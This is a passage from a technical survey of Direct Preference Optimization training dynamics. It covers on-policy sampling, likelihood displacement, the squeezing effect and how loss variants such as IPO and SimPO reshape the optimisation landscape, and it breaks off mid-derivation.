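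### Which pairs to sample

So far the set of pairs has been fixed. In online DPO, the trainer generates new responses during training and obtains labels for them, so the choice of pairs can speed up convergence. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse this choice for tabular policies with exact gradients, Bradley–Terry preferences and rewards between 0 and 1. They track

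δ_ij = (r_i − r_j) − (s_i − s_j),

the true reward difference between responses i and j minus the difference between their implicit rewards. Training starts from the reference policy, where s_i = s_j, with step size 1/(β²K) for K responses.

If both responses in each pair are drawn uniformly, every |δ_ij| is at most 0.588^T after T steps. Shi and colleagues also show that uniform sampling cannot, in general, converge faster than linearly. Their counterexample has three responses with rewards 0, ⅓ and 1.

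The obstacle is that the logistic curve has a different slope for each pair. For small errors, the gradient from pair (i, j) is proportional to σ′(r_i − r_j)δ_ij, so uniform sampling corrects large reward gaps too slowly compared with small ones. Weighting each pair by 1/σ′(r_i − r_j) would fix this, and the weight has a convenient form:

1/σ′(x) = 2 + e^x + e^(−x).

The constant 2 corresponds to pairs drawn uniformly, and the exponentials to pairs with one response drawn in proportion to e^r and the other in proportion to e^(−r). A suitably scaled mixture of the two removes the linear part of the error in one step, leaving a remainder of order δ². Convergence is then quadratic. After T steps, |δ_ij| is at most 0.5^(2^T − 1), and the exponent in this bound roughly doubles with every step.

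For two responses whose rewards differ by 1, the errors are as follows.

| Step | Uniform sampling | Reward-guided mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.076 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.00001 |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

With only two responses, the mixture has the same effect as a larger step size, because it raises a weight from 4 to 5.09. With more responses, no single step size suits every pair, and the improvement comes from the sampling weights.

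The true rewards are unknown in practice, so a second mixture uses the policy's implicit rewards. Its error is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1). When the gradients are noisy, both mixtures reach a root-mean-square error of at most 14 times the noise scale, in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of 1/noise. To achieve this, the second mixture must also discard some pairs with large margins. Shi and colleagues leave open whether uniform sampling can match these results under noise, though it did worse in their simulations.

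No language model can use these samplers as stated. A uniform draw from all responses would be a string of random tokens. The theory also scales the gradient of the average loss by a factor proportional to K/β², with K around 10⁵¹⁰. The theorem motivates a practical version but does not cover it. This version replaces the uniform distribution with one concentrated on plausible responses and approximates the tilted distributions by mixing logits. Shi and colleagues report that it improves on ordinary DPO by more than 7.4% on the Safe-RLHF data set and 5.4% on Iterative-Prompt.

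### How on-policy sampling improves its own data

The quadratic rate is measured in gradient steps and assumes the loss is known exactly. Labels cost money, so the number of labelled pairs can matter more than the number of steps. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies how many labelled pairs are needed for log-linear policies with Bradley–Terry preferences and a realisable target π⋆. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of pairs, an annotator labels them, and training minimises the DPO loss on that batch exactly. The reference policy stays fixed throughout.

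The coverage number C is the smallest factor for which, in every feature direction, the variance under π⋆ is at most C times the variance under the sampling policy. A large C means that the sampling policy rarely produces the contrasts that matter under π⋆. If the sampling policy's parameters are at distance r from those of π⋆, C can be as large as e^(2r), so reducing this distance also makes the next batch more informative.

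Ignoring constants and logarithms, the squared distance after a round is C divided by the batch size. In the worst case, C = e^(2r), where r is the distance at the start of the round. With a starting distance of 5 and batches of 5,500 pairs, the distance falls to 2.0, 0.10, 0.015 and 0.014 over four rounds, and the batch size keeps it from falling much further. Sampling all 22,000 pairs from the starting policy would leave a distance of 1.0. With fewer than about 880 pairs per batch, the first round isn't guaranteed to reduce the distance, so later rounds aren't either.

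For a target error ε and starting distance R, the theorem gives a total of order

C log(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger,

up to logarithms, assuming that β is of order 1/R. Any method that samples only from the starting policy needs at least order C/ε² in the worst case. On-policy sampling thus removes the multiplication of C by 1/ε², but its batches must still be at least of order C, which can grow exponentially with R. The full bound also contains the number of features and the inverse of the smallest feature variance under π⋆. Kim, Yun and colleagues show that drawing half of each batch from a specially designed distribution removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. Computing that distribution requires an optimisation over all responses to every prompt.

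In their chat experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with a reward model as annotator. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 41.3% after three epochs of DPO on fixed data. With on-policy DPO, it was 39.8% after the first round, 43.2% after the second and 45.4% after the third. On-policy DPO overtook the fixed-data run in the second round, as one would expect if the benefit comes from fresh samples. The result does not isolate coverage as the cause, because new data can also help by reducing overfitting.

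### The linear alignment model

Resetting the reference policy in every round changes which policy DPO converges to, as well as how fast it converges. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses this exactly in a simple model. A prompt is a vector x, a response is a single number y, and the ideal response is w⋆ᵀx. The reward is −(y − w⋆ᵀx)², and the policy draws y from a normal distribution with mean wᵀx and variance s².

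For a normal reference with variance s₀², the optimum π⋆ is again normal, and the inverse variances add:

1/s₁² = 1/s₀² + 2/β.

If the new policy becomes the next reference, every round adds another 2/β. After t rounds,

s_t² = βs₀²/(β + 2ts₀²), and w_t − w⋆ = [β/(β + 2ts₀²)](w₀ − w⋆).

With s₀² = 1 and β = 0.1, the variance falls to 1/21 (about 0.048) after one round and 1/201 (about 0.005) after ten. The error in w shrinks by the same factors. After the large first drop, both therefore shrink only roughly as 1/t, even though each round reaches its exact minimum.

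Kim, Bai and colleagues describe this as convergence to the true model because the responses approach w⋆ᵀx. The variance also tends to zero, which is the collapse described earlier for repeated training with a reset reference. Kim, Yun and colleagues regard this collapse as a failure because their target is the original π⋆, whose variance here is 0.048. They also saw a slight decline with REBEL, which fits log-ratios to reward differences and resets its reference each round. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and was 42.9% in the fifth.

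In the linear model, the safe step size depends on the variance s_t² as well as on β². At the start of a round, when every margin is zero, the curvature in w is β²/(2s_t²) times the average of xxᵀ. The variance drops from 1 to 1/21 in the first round, so the curvature at the start of the second round is 21 times as large. A step size at the edge of stability in the first round would be far too large in the second.

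Better responses can also increase the curvature. Suppose one response in each pair is the best of many samples, some of which are close to the ideal response w⋆ᵀx. If the policy's mean is d standard deviations from the ideal, choosing the best sample multiplies the curvature by about (1 + d²)/2. This factor is 5 for d = 3 but only ½ for d = 0, so the method helps most when the policy is still far from the ideal.

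Kim, Bai and colleagues tried a related procedure on an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model, replacing the preferred responses with the highest-scoring samples from the latest model. After two rounds, the resulting model won 58.6% of comparisons against one trained on the original pairs. The winning model had also gone through an extra training stage, so better responses may not explain the whole difference.

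### Networks close to their starting weights

A network's margin is not linear in its weights, but it is approximately linear for small changes. If training starts at weights θ₀ that equal the reference, then

m_i(θ) ≈ ⟨Φ_i, θ − θ₀⟩, with Φ_i = β[∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)] at θ₀.

The neural tangent kernel approximation treats the gradients at the starting weights as fixed features. DPO then becomes logistic regression on the gradient differences Φ_i, so the results for log-linear policies apply. If conflicting labels create a finite minimum, gradient descent approaches it at a linear rate.

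With more parameters than pairs, the data are usually separable, meaning some direction raises every margin at once. The weights of the linearised model then grow without bound. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, apply a 2018 theorem on logistic regression by Daniel Soudry and co-authors to this case. The direction of the weight change approaches the maximum-margin direction, the unit vector u that maximises the smallest ⟨u, Φ_i⟩. This happens because σ(−m) is close to e^(−m) once the margins are large, so the pairs with the smallest margins dominate the gradient.

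The direction of the weights can converge very slowly. Suppose there are two pairs, with Φ₁ = (2, 0) and Φ₂ = (0, 1). Training starts in the direction (2, 1), which favours the pair with the longer gradient. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 2), which gives both pairs equal margins. Under gradient flow on the summed loss, the ratio of the second weight to the first approaches 2, but it starts at ½ and reaches only 1.53 at time 100 and 1.82 at time 1,000,000.

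Sasaki and Sato measured the share of total gradient weight on the top tenth of 1,000 pairs. In GPT-2 models, this share rose from about 11% to between 40% and 44% over 1,000 epochs. They also report that gradient weight concentrates on few pairs within three epochs when they fully fine-tune models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This fits the mechanism, but concentration alone does not establish that the model's parameters point in the maximum-margin direction.

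The theorem's more basic limitation for real networks is that the linear approximation holds only near θ₀, whereas the maximum-margin result describes weights that move infinitely far from it. The result is exact for the linearised model, but for the real network it can at most describe a tendency before the approximation breaks down.

### What holds for networks in general

Away from the starting weights, the available guarantee is approach to a stationary point. By the descent bound given earlier, a gradient step of size 1/h lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2h) if no curvature along the path exceeds h. DPO starts at a loss of log 2 and the loss can never fall below zero, so the smallest squared gradient over T steps is at most

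2h log 2/T ≈ 1.39h/T.

With random minibatches and bounded noise, the corresponding bound on the average squared gradient shrinks only as 1/√T.

The gradient norms that Qu and colleagues measured give a lower bound on h. Early in their run, the loss was still close to 0.69 and the gradient norm was about 30. A step of size 1/h would lower the loss by at least 900/(2h). The loss cannot fall by more than 0.69, so h must be at least about 650. Even with h = 650, the bound guarantees only that the smallest gradient norm over 400 exact gradient steps is at most 1.5.

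A small gradient can also have several causes in a network. The policy may already rank the pairs correctly by wide margins, the gradients of different pairs may cancel, or the margins may have reached a local peak in the weights, as in the earlier example z = 3w − w³.

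## Why DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can converge quickly while the preferred responses become less likely. The margin grows whenever the dispreferred response loses log-probability faster than the preferred one. In practice, both often fall, and researchers call the drop in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement".

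### How one step changes both probabilities

For a single pair, write g_w and g_l for the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x) in the parameters. A DPO step moves the parameters by c(g_w − g_l), where c = ηβσ(−m) is positive. To first order, each log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this movement:

Δ log π(y_w|x) ≈ c(‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩)

Δ log π(y_l|x) ≈ c(⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²)

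The difference between the two changes is c‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so a small step cannot shrink the margin, but the sign of each change depends on the inner product of g_w and g_l.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with g_w = (1, 1) and g_l = (2, 1). Then ‖g_w‖² = 2, ‖g_l‖² = 5 and ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ = 3. In units of c, the preferred log-probability changes by 2 − 3 = −1 and the dispreferred one by 3 − 5 = −2. The step lowers only the first parameter. This reduces both log-probabilities, but the dispreferred one falls twice as much, so the margin grows.

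*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* calls this coupling gradient entanglement. If the inner product of g_w and g_l is smaller than both gradients' squared lengths, the probability of the preferred response rises and that of the dispreferred response falls. If the inner product lies between the squared lengths, both probabilities fall when g_l is the longer gradient and rise when g_w is. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality rules out an inner product larger than both squared lengths. In the paper's experiments, g_l was often longer.

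Other losses weight the two gradients differently and move the parameters by η(d_w g_w − d_l g_l). The conditions become

⟨g_w, g_l⟩ ≤ (d_w/d_l)‖g_w‖² for the preferred response to rise, and

⟨g_w, g_l⟩ ≤ (d_l/d_w)‖g_l‖² for the dispreferred response to fall.

In the example above, both conditions hold only if d_w/d_l lies between 1.5 and 1.67, so the window can be narrow. DPO has d_w = d_l, so its ratio is 1, which is outside this window. Setting d_w/d_l to ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖, which is 1.58 here, always puts it inside the window.

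Adding a supervised term for the preferred response increases d_w, which makes that response's probability more likely to rise. This matched training runs with Mistral 7B on TL;DR, a data set of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, where DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both responses and losses with a supervised term raised that of the preferred one. With SimPO, whose length normalisation sets the ratio to |y_l|/|y_w|, both average log-probabilities fell.

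### Why the two gradients overlap

With a tabular policy, a gradient step on one pair changes the log-probability of the preferred response by c(1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l)), where c > 0. This change is always positive, so a step on a single pair can lower the preferred response's probability only if responses share parameters.

Tokens that both responses contain are one source of overlap. In the earlier example of "It is safe" and "It was safe", suppose the last word has only one alternative. The model gives "safe" probability 0.9 after "It is" and 0.6 after "It was", and the same two logits control the last word in both contexts. The preferred response's gradient in these logits is (0.1, −0.1) and the dispreferred response's is (0.4, −0.4). Because the dispreferred response's gradient is larger, the update lowers the log-probability of "safe" after "It is" by 0.06c. The log-probability of "is"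 rises by c if "is" and "was" start out equally likely, so about 17 shared tokens of this kind would cancel that gain.

*A Common Pitfall* proves a general version under the assumption that the model is more confident of the shared tokens after the preferred beginning than after the rejected one. It tests this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements. The log-probability of the preferred answer rose when the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when both answers continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

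### Where the probability goes

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response even when that response is a single token. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time, where each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

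| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |

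To explain these results, Razin and colleagues look at the last stage of the network. The model turns its input into a vector h, the hidden embedding, and computes the logit of token z as ⟨W_z, h⟩, where W_z is the token's unembedding vector. If h can move freely, a DPO step shifts it by c(W_w − W_l). The logit of every token z then changes by

c⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩.

Tokens whose vectors point along W_w − W_l gain the most probability, even if they never appear in the data. The preferred token tends to lose probability when its vector, W_w, is similar to the dispreferred token's vector, W_l, because subtracting W_l removes much of W_w.

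For example, let the unembedding vectors be (10, 0) for No, (20, 10) for Never and (−10, 0) for Yes, so that the first coordinate measures negation. With h = (0.2, −0.8), the model answers No with probability 0.98 and Yes with probability 0.02. Training the model to prefer No over Never pushes h in the direction (−10, −10), away from negation. Once h reaches (−0.2, −1.2), the probabilities of Yes and No have swapped, even though the log-probability gap between No and Never has grown from 6 to 14. At β = 0.1 the margin is only 0.8, so the gradient still pushes h in the same direction.

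Training the unembedding vectors as well favours the preferred token, but in this example that effect starts out about 200 times weaker. *A Common Pitfall* can prove that single-token answers behave well because its proof freezes h and trains only the last layer, leaving only this effect.

For longer responses, the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions matter too. Writing S_w and S_l for these sums, Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

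⟨S_w, S_l⟩ − ‖S_w‖².

This score has the same form as the entanglement condition, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients, and it takes a single forward pass to compute. The exact theorem gives each inner product its own coefficient, while the score sets every coefficient to 1. Among subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, those with higher scores had larger falls in the preferred log-probability for every model tested. The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict the fall.

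### Refusals that turn into compliance

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and trained models to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs contrasted two similar responses, much like "No" and "Never". On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The data did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

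The size of the drop depends on the training setup. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* repeated the test in 2026 with Gemma-2B-IT, using one epoch and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and DPO lowered the refusal rate only from 80.5% to 77.0%.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) isolates the downward push on the dispreferred response. A gradient step of size a that lowers log π(l) reduces the logit of token l by a(1 − π(l)) and raises the logit of every other token j by aπ(j). The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. The table shows a step of size 1 on a three-token distribution.

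| Token | Before | After pushing down C | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.956 | 0.882 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.043 | 0.107 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing down the unlikely token C also cuts B's probability by more than half, and everything B loses goes to A. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Pushing down the likely token A has a much milder effect and raises the probabilities of both B and C. They use this contrast to explain why DPO often works better on a model's own samples, which are less likely to come from the improbable part of its distribution.

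When the two compared tokens share a softmax, though, the normaliser cancels and a DPO step changes only their logits, so no squeezing occurs. Squeezing requires the upward and downward pushes to act on different contexts, as they do after the first token where the responses differ. Ren and Sutherland prove the effect for the downward push alone and acknowledge that combining the two pushes is more complicated.

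Their experiments fit this account. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked many kinds of response, including paraphrases of both answers. All of these became less likely during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they measured the log-probability of the model's top token at every position of the preferred response. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, so the distributions had become much more peaked, which makes repetitive text more likely.

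A counterintuitive remedy is therefore to fine-tune on both responses before DPO, so that the dispreferred one is no longer improbable. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned on preferred responses alone. After both models were trained with DPO for four epochs, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, which also lowers the probability of some responses.

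### Curvature and sharpness-aware minimisation

The 2026 analysis of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) connects squeezing to curvature. It keeps the simplified setting of one softmax with fixed features and treats the dispreferred token l as a label to unlearn. The residual r is the vector of probabilities minus 1 in position l. The Hessian of the cross-entropy in the logits is H = diag(π) − ππᵀ. When training pushes l down, the component of r along an eigenvector of H with curvature λ is multiplied at each step by about

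1 + ηsλ,

where s is the squared length of the feature vector. The residual thus grows fastest in the directions of highest curvature. For the three-token distribution above, the highest curvature is 0.167, and its direction shifts probability between A and B. The other direction, which mainly moves C against the other two, has a curvature of only 0.0145. This is another way to see why a push aimed at C does so much damage to B.

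SAM computes the gradient at a nearby point with higher loss, a distance ρ uphill, and applies it at the original point. For the dispreferred token, uphill means making it temporarily more likely, and pushing down a likelier token squeezes less. In the formula, the growth factor becomes

1 + ηs(λ − ρ′λ²),

where ρ′ is proportional to ρ. The correction grows with the square of the curvature, so it slows the steepest directions most. Ordinary SAM nearly doubles the cost of training. The version in the paper, logits-SAM, perturbs only the output layer and adds 2–3% to training time.

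When Pythia-2.8B learned to summarise TL;DR posts, SAM raised the probability of the preferred summaries and stopped the model's most confident responses from gaining. Logits-SAM also improved the quality of the output:

| Test | DPO | DPO with logits-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, chat: wins against preferred answers | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B, TL;DR: wins against preferred summaries | 34.8% | 36.6% |
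| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2: length-controlled wins | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard: wins | 19.0% | 23.1% |

The gains depend on choosing ρ well. On TL;DR, two of the three values tested gave a lower win rate against the preferred summaries than plain DPO. The theory covers only single steps on one softmax, so these results support the method more directly than they support the explanation.

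### Filtering pairs and limiting the downward push

Filtering removes the pairs that cause displacement and leaves the loss function unchanged. In their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and refusal rates no longer fell. (Without normalisation, the score tends to be higher simply because the dispreferred response is longer.) Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the fall, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

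The 2026 study removed only half of the pairs and combined filtering with logits-SAM on Gemma-2B-IT:

| Training | Refusals, training prompts | Refusals, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO on filtered pairs | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| Filtered pairs and logits-SAM | 93.2% | 87.7% |

The test percentages are based on 65 prompts, so DPO and DPO with logits-SAM differ by three answers. Combining both remedies gained eleven answers over DPO, which is harder to attribute to chance.

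A third approach limits the push on the dispreferred response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds that squeezing in models that handle images and text comes mainly from "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that the model already considers unlikely. DPO's weight σ(−m) often stays too large to suppress their effect. SLiC, which replaces the logistic curve with a hinge, stops pushing once the gap in log-probability exceeds a threshold. Weakening the downward push too much can make the dispreferred response more likely. In the example with g_w = (1, 1) and g_l = (2, 1), this happens when the push is multiplied by less than 0.6.

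### Changing the divergence

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, from which DPO is derived, with other f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of f(t) over the reference policy, where t = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and KL is the case f(t) = t log t. The implicit reward then becomes βf′(t). Earlier work required f to be convex. Pipano and colleagues prove that, if f′(t) has a limit as t approaches zero, the derivation works if and only if that limit is −∞. The infinite slope guarantees that the optimal policy gives every response nonzero probability.

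Their second condition concerns displacement. They show that the same loss also follows from an objective that penalises drift only on the responses in the data. If f is lowest at a ratio c of at most 1, and some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it, every optimum of that objective gives each response in the data at most c times its reference probability. For KL, c is 1/e, or about 0.37. An f with its minimum at 1 or above is therefore necessary to rule out optima that lower these probabilities, though they do not prove it sufficient.

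The SquaredPO loss uses f(t) = ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1, where t is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Its implicit reward is β(log t)/t, which drops steeply as a response becomes less likely. If the dispreferred response's probability has fallen by a factor of e⁵ and the preferred one's has not changed, then at β = 0.01, the value used in the SquaredPO experiments, the margin is 7.4 under SquaredPO and 0.05 under DPO. The sigmoid weight on the gradient is therefore close to zero under SquaredPO but still near its initial value of ½ under DPO. Because f is not convex, the implicit reward peaks at t = e, and the gradient lowers the probability of a preferred response above that ratio and raises the probability of a dispreferred one above it.

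Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR and compared the results with the original model.

| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO still lowered the probability of preferred responses, but by less than DPO did. Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch became even less likely in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO prevents the damage from long training here, but its 51% win rate means it hardly improved on the original model.

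### When displacement is harmless

The optimal policy under the RLHF objective can give the preferred response a lower probability than the reference policy does. Suppose that the reference policy gives the preferred response probability 0.5, the dispreferred one 0.3 and a third response, which was not part of the comparison, 0.2. If their rewards are 1, 0 and 2, and β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.43, 0.10 and 0.47. The preferred response loses probability because the third response has a higher reward. If the third response were worse than the preferred one, the same fall would be a mistake.

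The probability of one exact wording also matters little for long responses, since a model can refuse a request or explain a theorem in many ways. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, as when Llama-3-8B shifted probability from "Yes" to variants of the same word. Because DPO works well for general instruction following, they infer that displacement is often benign there.

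A fall in the preferred response's probability is more dangerous when that response is close to ideal and most alternatives are worse, as with a correct proof, working code or an answer written by a much stronger model. For refusals, the log-probability of the preferred wording can fall because the model is phrasing its refusals differently or because it is refusing less often. The log-probability alone doesn't show which, but sampling answers and counting the refusals does.

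## How SimPO, IPO and other losses change the landscape

Many successors of DPO change its loss to avoid displacement, overfitting or the need to run a reference model. They may replace the logistic curve, drop the reference policy, divide log-probabilities by response length or add a target margin. SimPO does the last three. Each change alters a different feature of the landscape.

### The curve applied to the margin

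Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write many of these losses as the average of f(m), where m is the DPO margin and f is a fixed function. They took the functions from binary classification, since a pair with a negative margin is in effect a misclassified example. They require f to slope downwards at m = 0, so that training starts by raising the margin.

| Loss | f(m) | Slope at −5 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 5 | Curvature at 5 |
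|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | −0.99 | −0.5 | −0.007 | 0.007 |
| Squared (IPO) | (m − 1)² | −12 | −2 | 8 | 2 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | −148 | −1 | −0.007 | 0.007 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − m)² | −12 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^m)² | −0.013 | −0.25 | −0.00009 | 0.0002 |

(The squared loss here aims at a margin of 1, whereas the original IPO aims at one half. The difference is only a rescaling of β.)

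For a tabular or log-linear policy the margin is linear in the parameters, so any convex f gives a convex loss. Tang and colleagues list all six curves as convex, but the Savage loss is not. It stays between 0 and 1 and is concave for margins below −log 2 (about −0.69). The loss is therefore nearly flat for badly misranked pairs, which protects training from wrong labels but also makes real mistakes slow to correct.

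The loss curves also reach their minima at different margins. If one response beats another in a share P of comparisons, the logistic loss for that pair is lowest at a margin of log[P/(1−P)], the squared loss at 2P − 1, and the hinge loss at 1 for every P between ½ and 1. Raising P from 0.731 to 0.999 moves the logistic optimum from 1 to 6.9 and the squared optimum from 0.46 to 1.00. The hinge optimum stays at 1, so it does not reflect how strong the preference is.

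For a log-linear policy, IPO is ordinary least squares. Its Hessian is constant and equals 2β² times the average of vvᵀ, where v is the feature difference of a pair. A finite minimum always exists, even when the labels are unanimous. With a suitable step size, each gradient step multiplies the parameter error by at most 1 − λ_min/λ_max, without the factor that slows DPO when margins are large. However, IPO also lowers margins that exceed its target. The gradient lowers the margin of a pair at 5 four times as strongly as it raises the margin of an untrained pair.

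Close to the reference policy, where margins are small, every smooth curve looks like a parabola:

f(m) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)m + ½f″(0)m².

The parabola approximating the logistic loss has its minimum at m = 2, and the squared loss has its minimum at m = 1, so early in training DPO behaves like IPO with half the β. Further from m = 0, the tails of the losses matter more. In Tang and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the squared and truncated quadratic losses performed best at β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. The exponential loss's parabola matches that of the squared loss, but training with it made the policy drift from the reference policy much as the logistic loss did, whose tail it shares.

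The quadratic term in this expansion keeps the policy near the reference, but it differs from a KL penalty. The gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of the gradient of ½(log π/π_ref)² over responses drawn from the current policy. The losses in this family apply a similar square to responses in the data set, so they don't directly restrain the policy on other responses. In the experiments, the quadratic term and the KL divergence rose together while the policy was near its starting point, but this relationship weakened in runs with a small β.

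### Curvature, coverage and the quality of the policy

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) relates the curvature of the loss to the quality of the trained policy. If a policy's population loss exceeds the minimum by a small ε, the KL divergence of that policy from the target is at most of order √(Cε/c). Here c is the curvature of the loss around its optimum, and C is a coverage constant, which limits how much larger the squared error in the log-probabilities can be under the target policy than in the data.

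Low curvature weakens the bound because very different margins can have almost the same loss. If the best margin for a pair is 7.3, any margin from 6.0 to 9.7 gives a logistic loss within 0.001 of the minimum. For the squared loss to be that close to its minimum, the margin must be within 0.03 of 7.3.

However, the target policy depends on the loss, so the standard in the theorem differs between the two losses. The target for the logistic loss can reproduce the preferences if they follow the Bradley–Terry model. The target for the squared loss can do so only if win probabilities are linear in reward differences, which Agarwal and colleagues consider less realistic.

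One experiment compared the logistic and squared losses by training a T5 model with 770 million parameters on TL;DR summaries. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the trained model's output with that of the starting model. Quality rose at a similar rate under both losses at first. It peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed under the logistic loss, but stayed high under the squared loss. By the end, the difference between the log-ratios of the two responses in each pair averaged 73 under the logistic loss and 4.7 under the squared loss.

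Agarwal and colleagues report final curvatures of 0.00066 for the logistic loss and 2.0 for the squared loss, a ratio of about 3,000. These are curvatures in m, but the theorem uses curvature in the log-ratios, which carries an extra factor of β². With their settings of β = 0.1 for the logistic loss and β = 0.5 for the squared loss, the ratio becomes about 75,000.

The collapse is consistent with the theorem but does not prove that low curvature caused it. The log-probabilities of the preferred responses also fell much further under the logistic loss, so displacement could also explain the result. The squared loss does not always perform better, either. In Meng and colleagues' 2024 tests on AlpacaEval 2, IPO had a lower length-controlled win rate than DPO in both Mistral-7B setups (11.8% versus 15.1%, and 20.3% versus 26.8%).

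### What changes without a reference policy

Without its length scaling and target margin, SimPO is DPO with a uniform reference policy. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and every pair is compared, the policy that minimises this loss is proportional to exp(r/β), regardless of the initial model. In the earlier example, the reference policy gave a dull answer probability 0.9 and a good one 0.1, with rewards of 0 and 1. At β = 1, the good answer has probability 0.23 under DPO's optimal policy and 0.73 under the reference-free one.

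If labellers have no preference between two responses and choose at random, the DPO loss is lowest when the responses' relative probability is the same as under the reference policy, so training leaves the policy where it started. The SimPO loss is lowest when the two responses have the same average log-probability per token, so training removes any difference in this average that the starting model had.

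Dividing by length changes the minimiser again. With γ = 0, it is

π(y) = exp(|y|(r(y) − c)/β),

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two responses of 100 and 200 tokens with equal rewards, and no alternatives, would get probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38.

For a language model, this optimum poorly predicts the result of training because there are so many meaningless strings. Choosing uniformly among 128,000 tokens gives a string an average log-probability of −11.8 per token, and so a SimPO score of −29 at β = 2.5. The optimum avoids random 100-token strings only if their reward is nearly 30 below that of ordinary text, which means they would win less than about one comparison in a trillion against it. Preference data contain no such strings, so the SimPO loss has no term that suppresses them. The starting model already makes them very unlikely, and short training with a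 small learning rate mostly preserves this.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared training with and without the reference policy, leaving out length scaling, which their theory does not cover. Keeping the reference gave consistently better summaries with the squared loss, but with the logistic loss both versions reached a similar peak and then collapsed.

### Unequal lengths and convexity

Write θ_y for the logit of a whole response in a tabular policy, n_w and n_l for the lengths of the preferred and dispreferred responses, and A for the softmax normaliser. The quantity inside SimPO's logistic function is

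m = β(θ_w/n_w − θ_l/n_l) + β(1/n_l − 1/n_w)A − γ.

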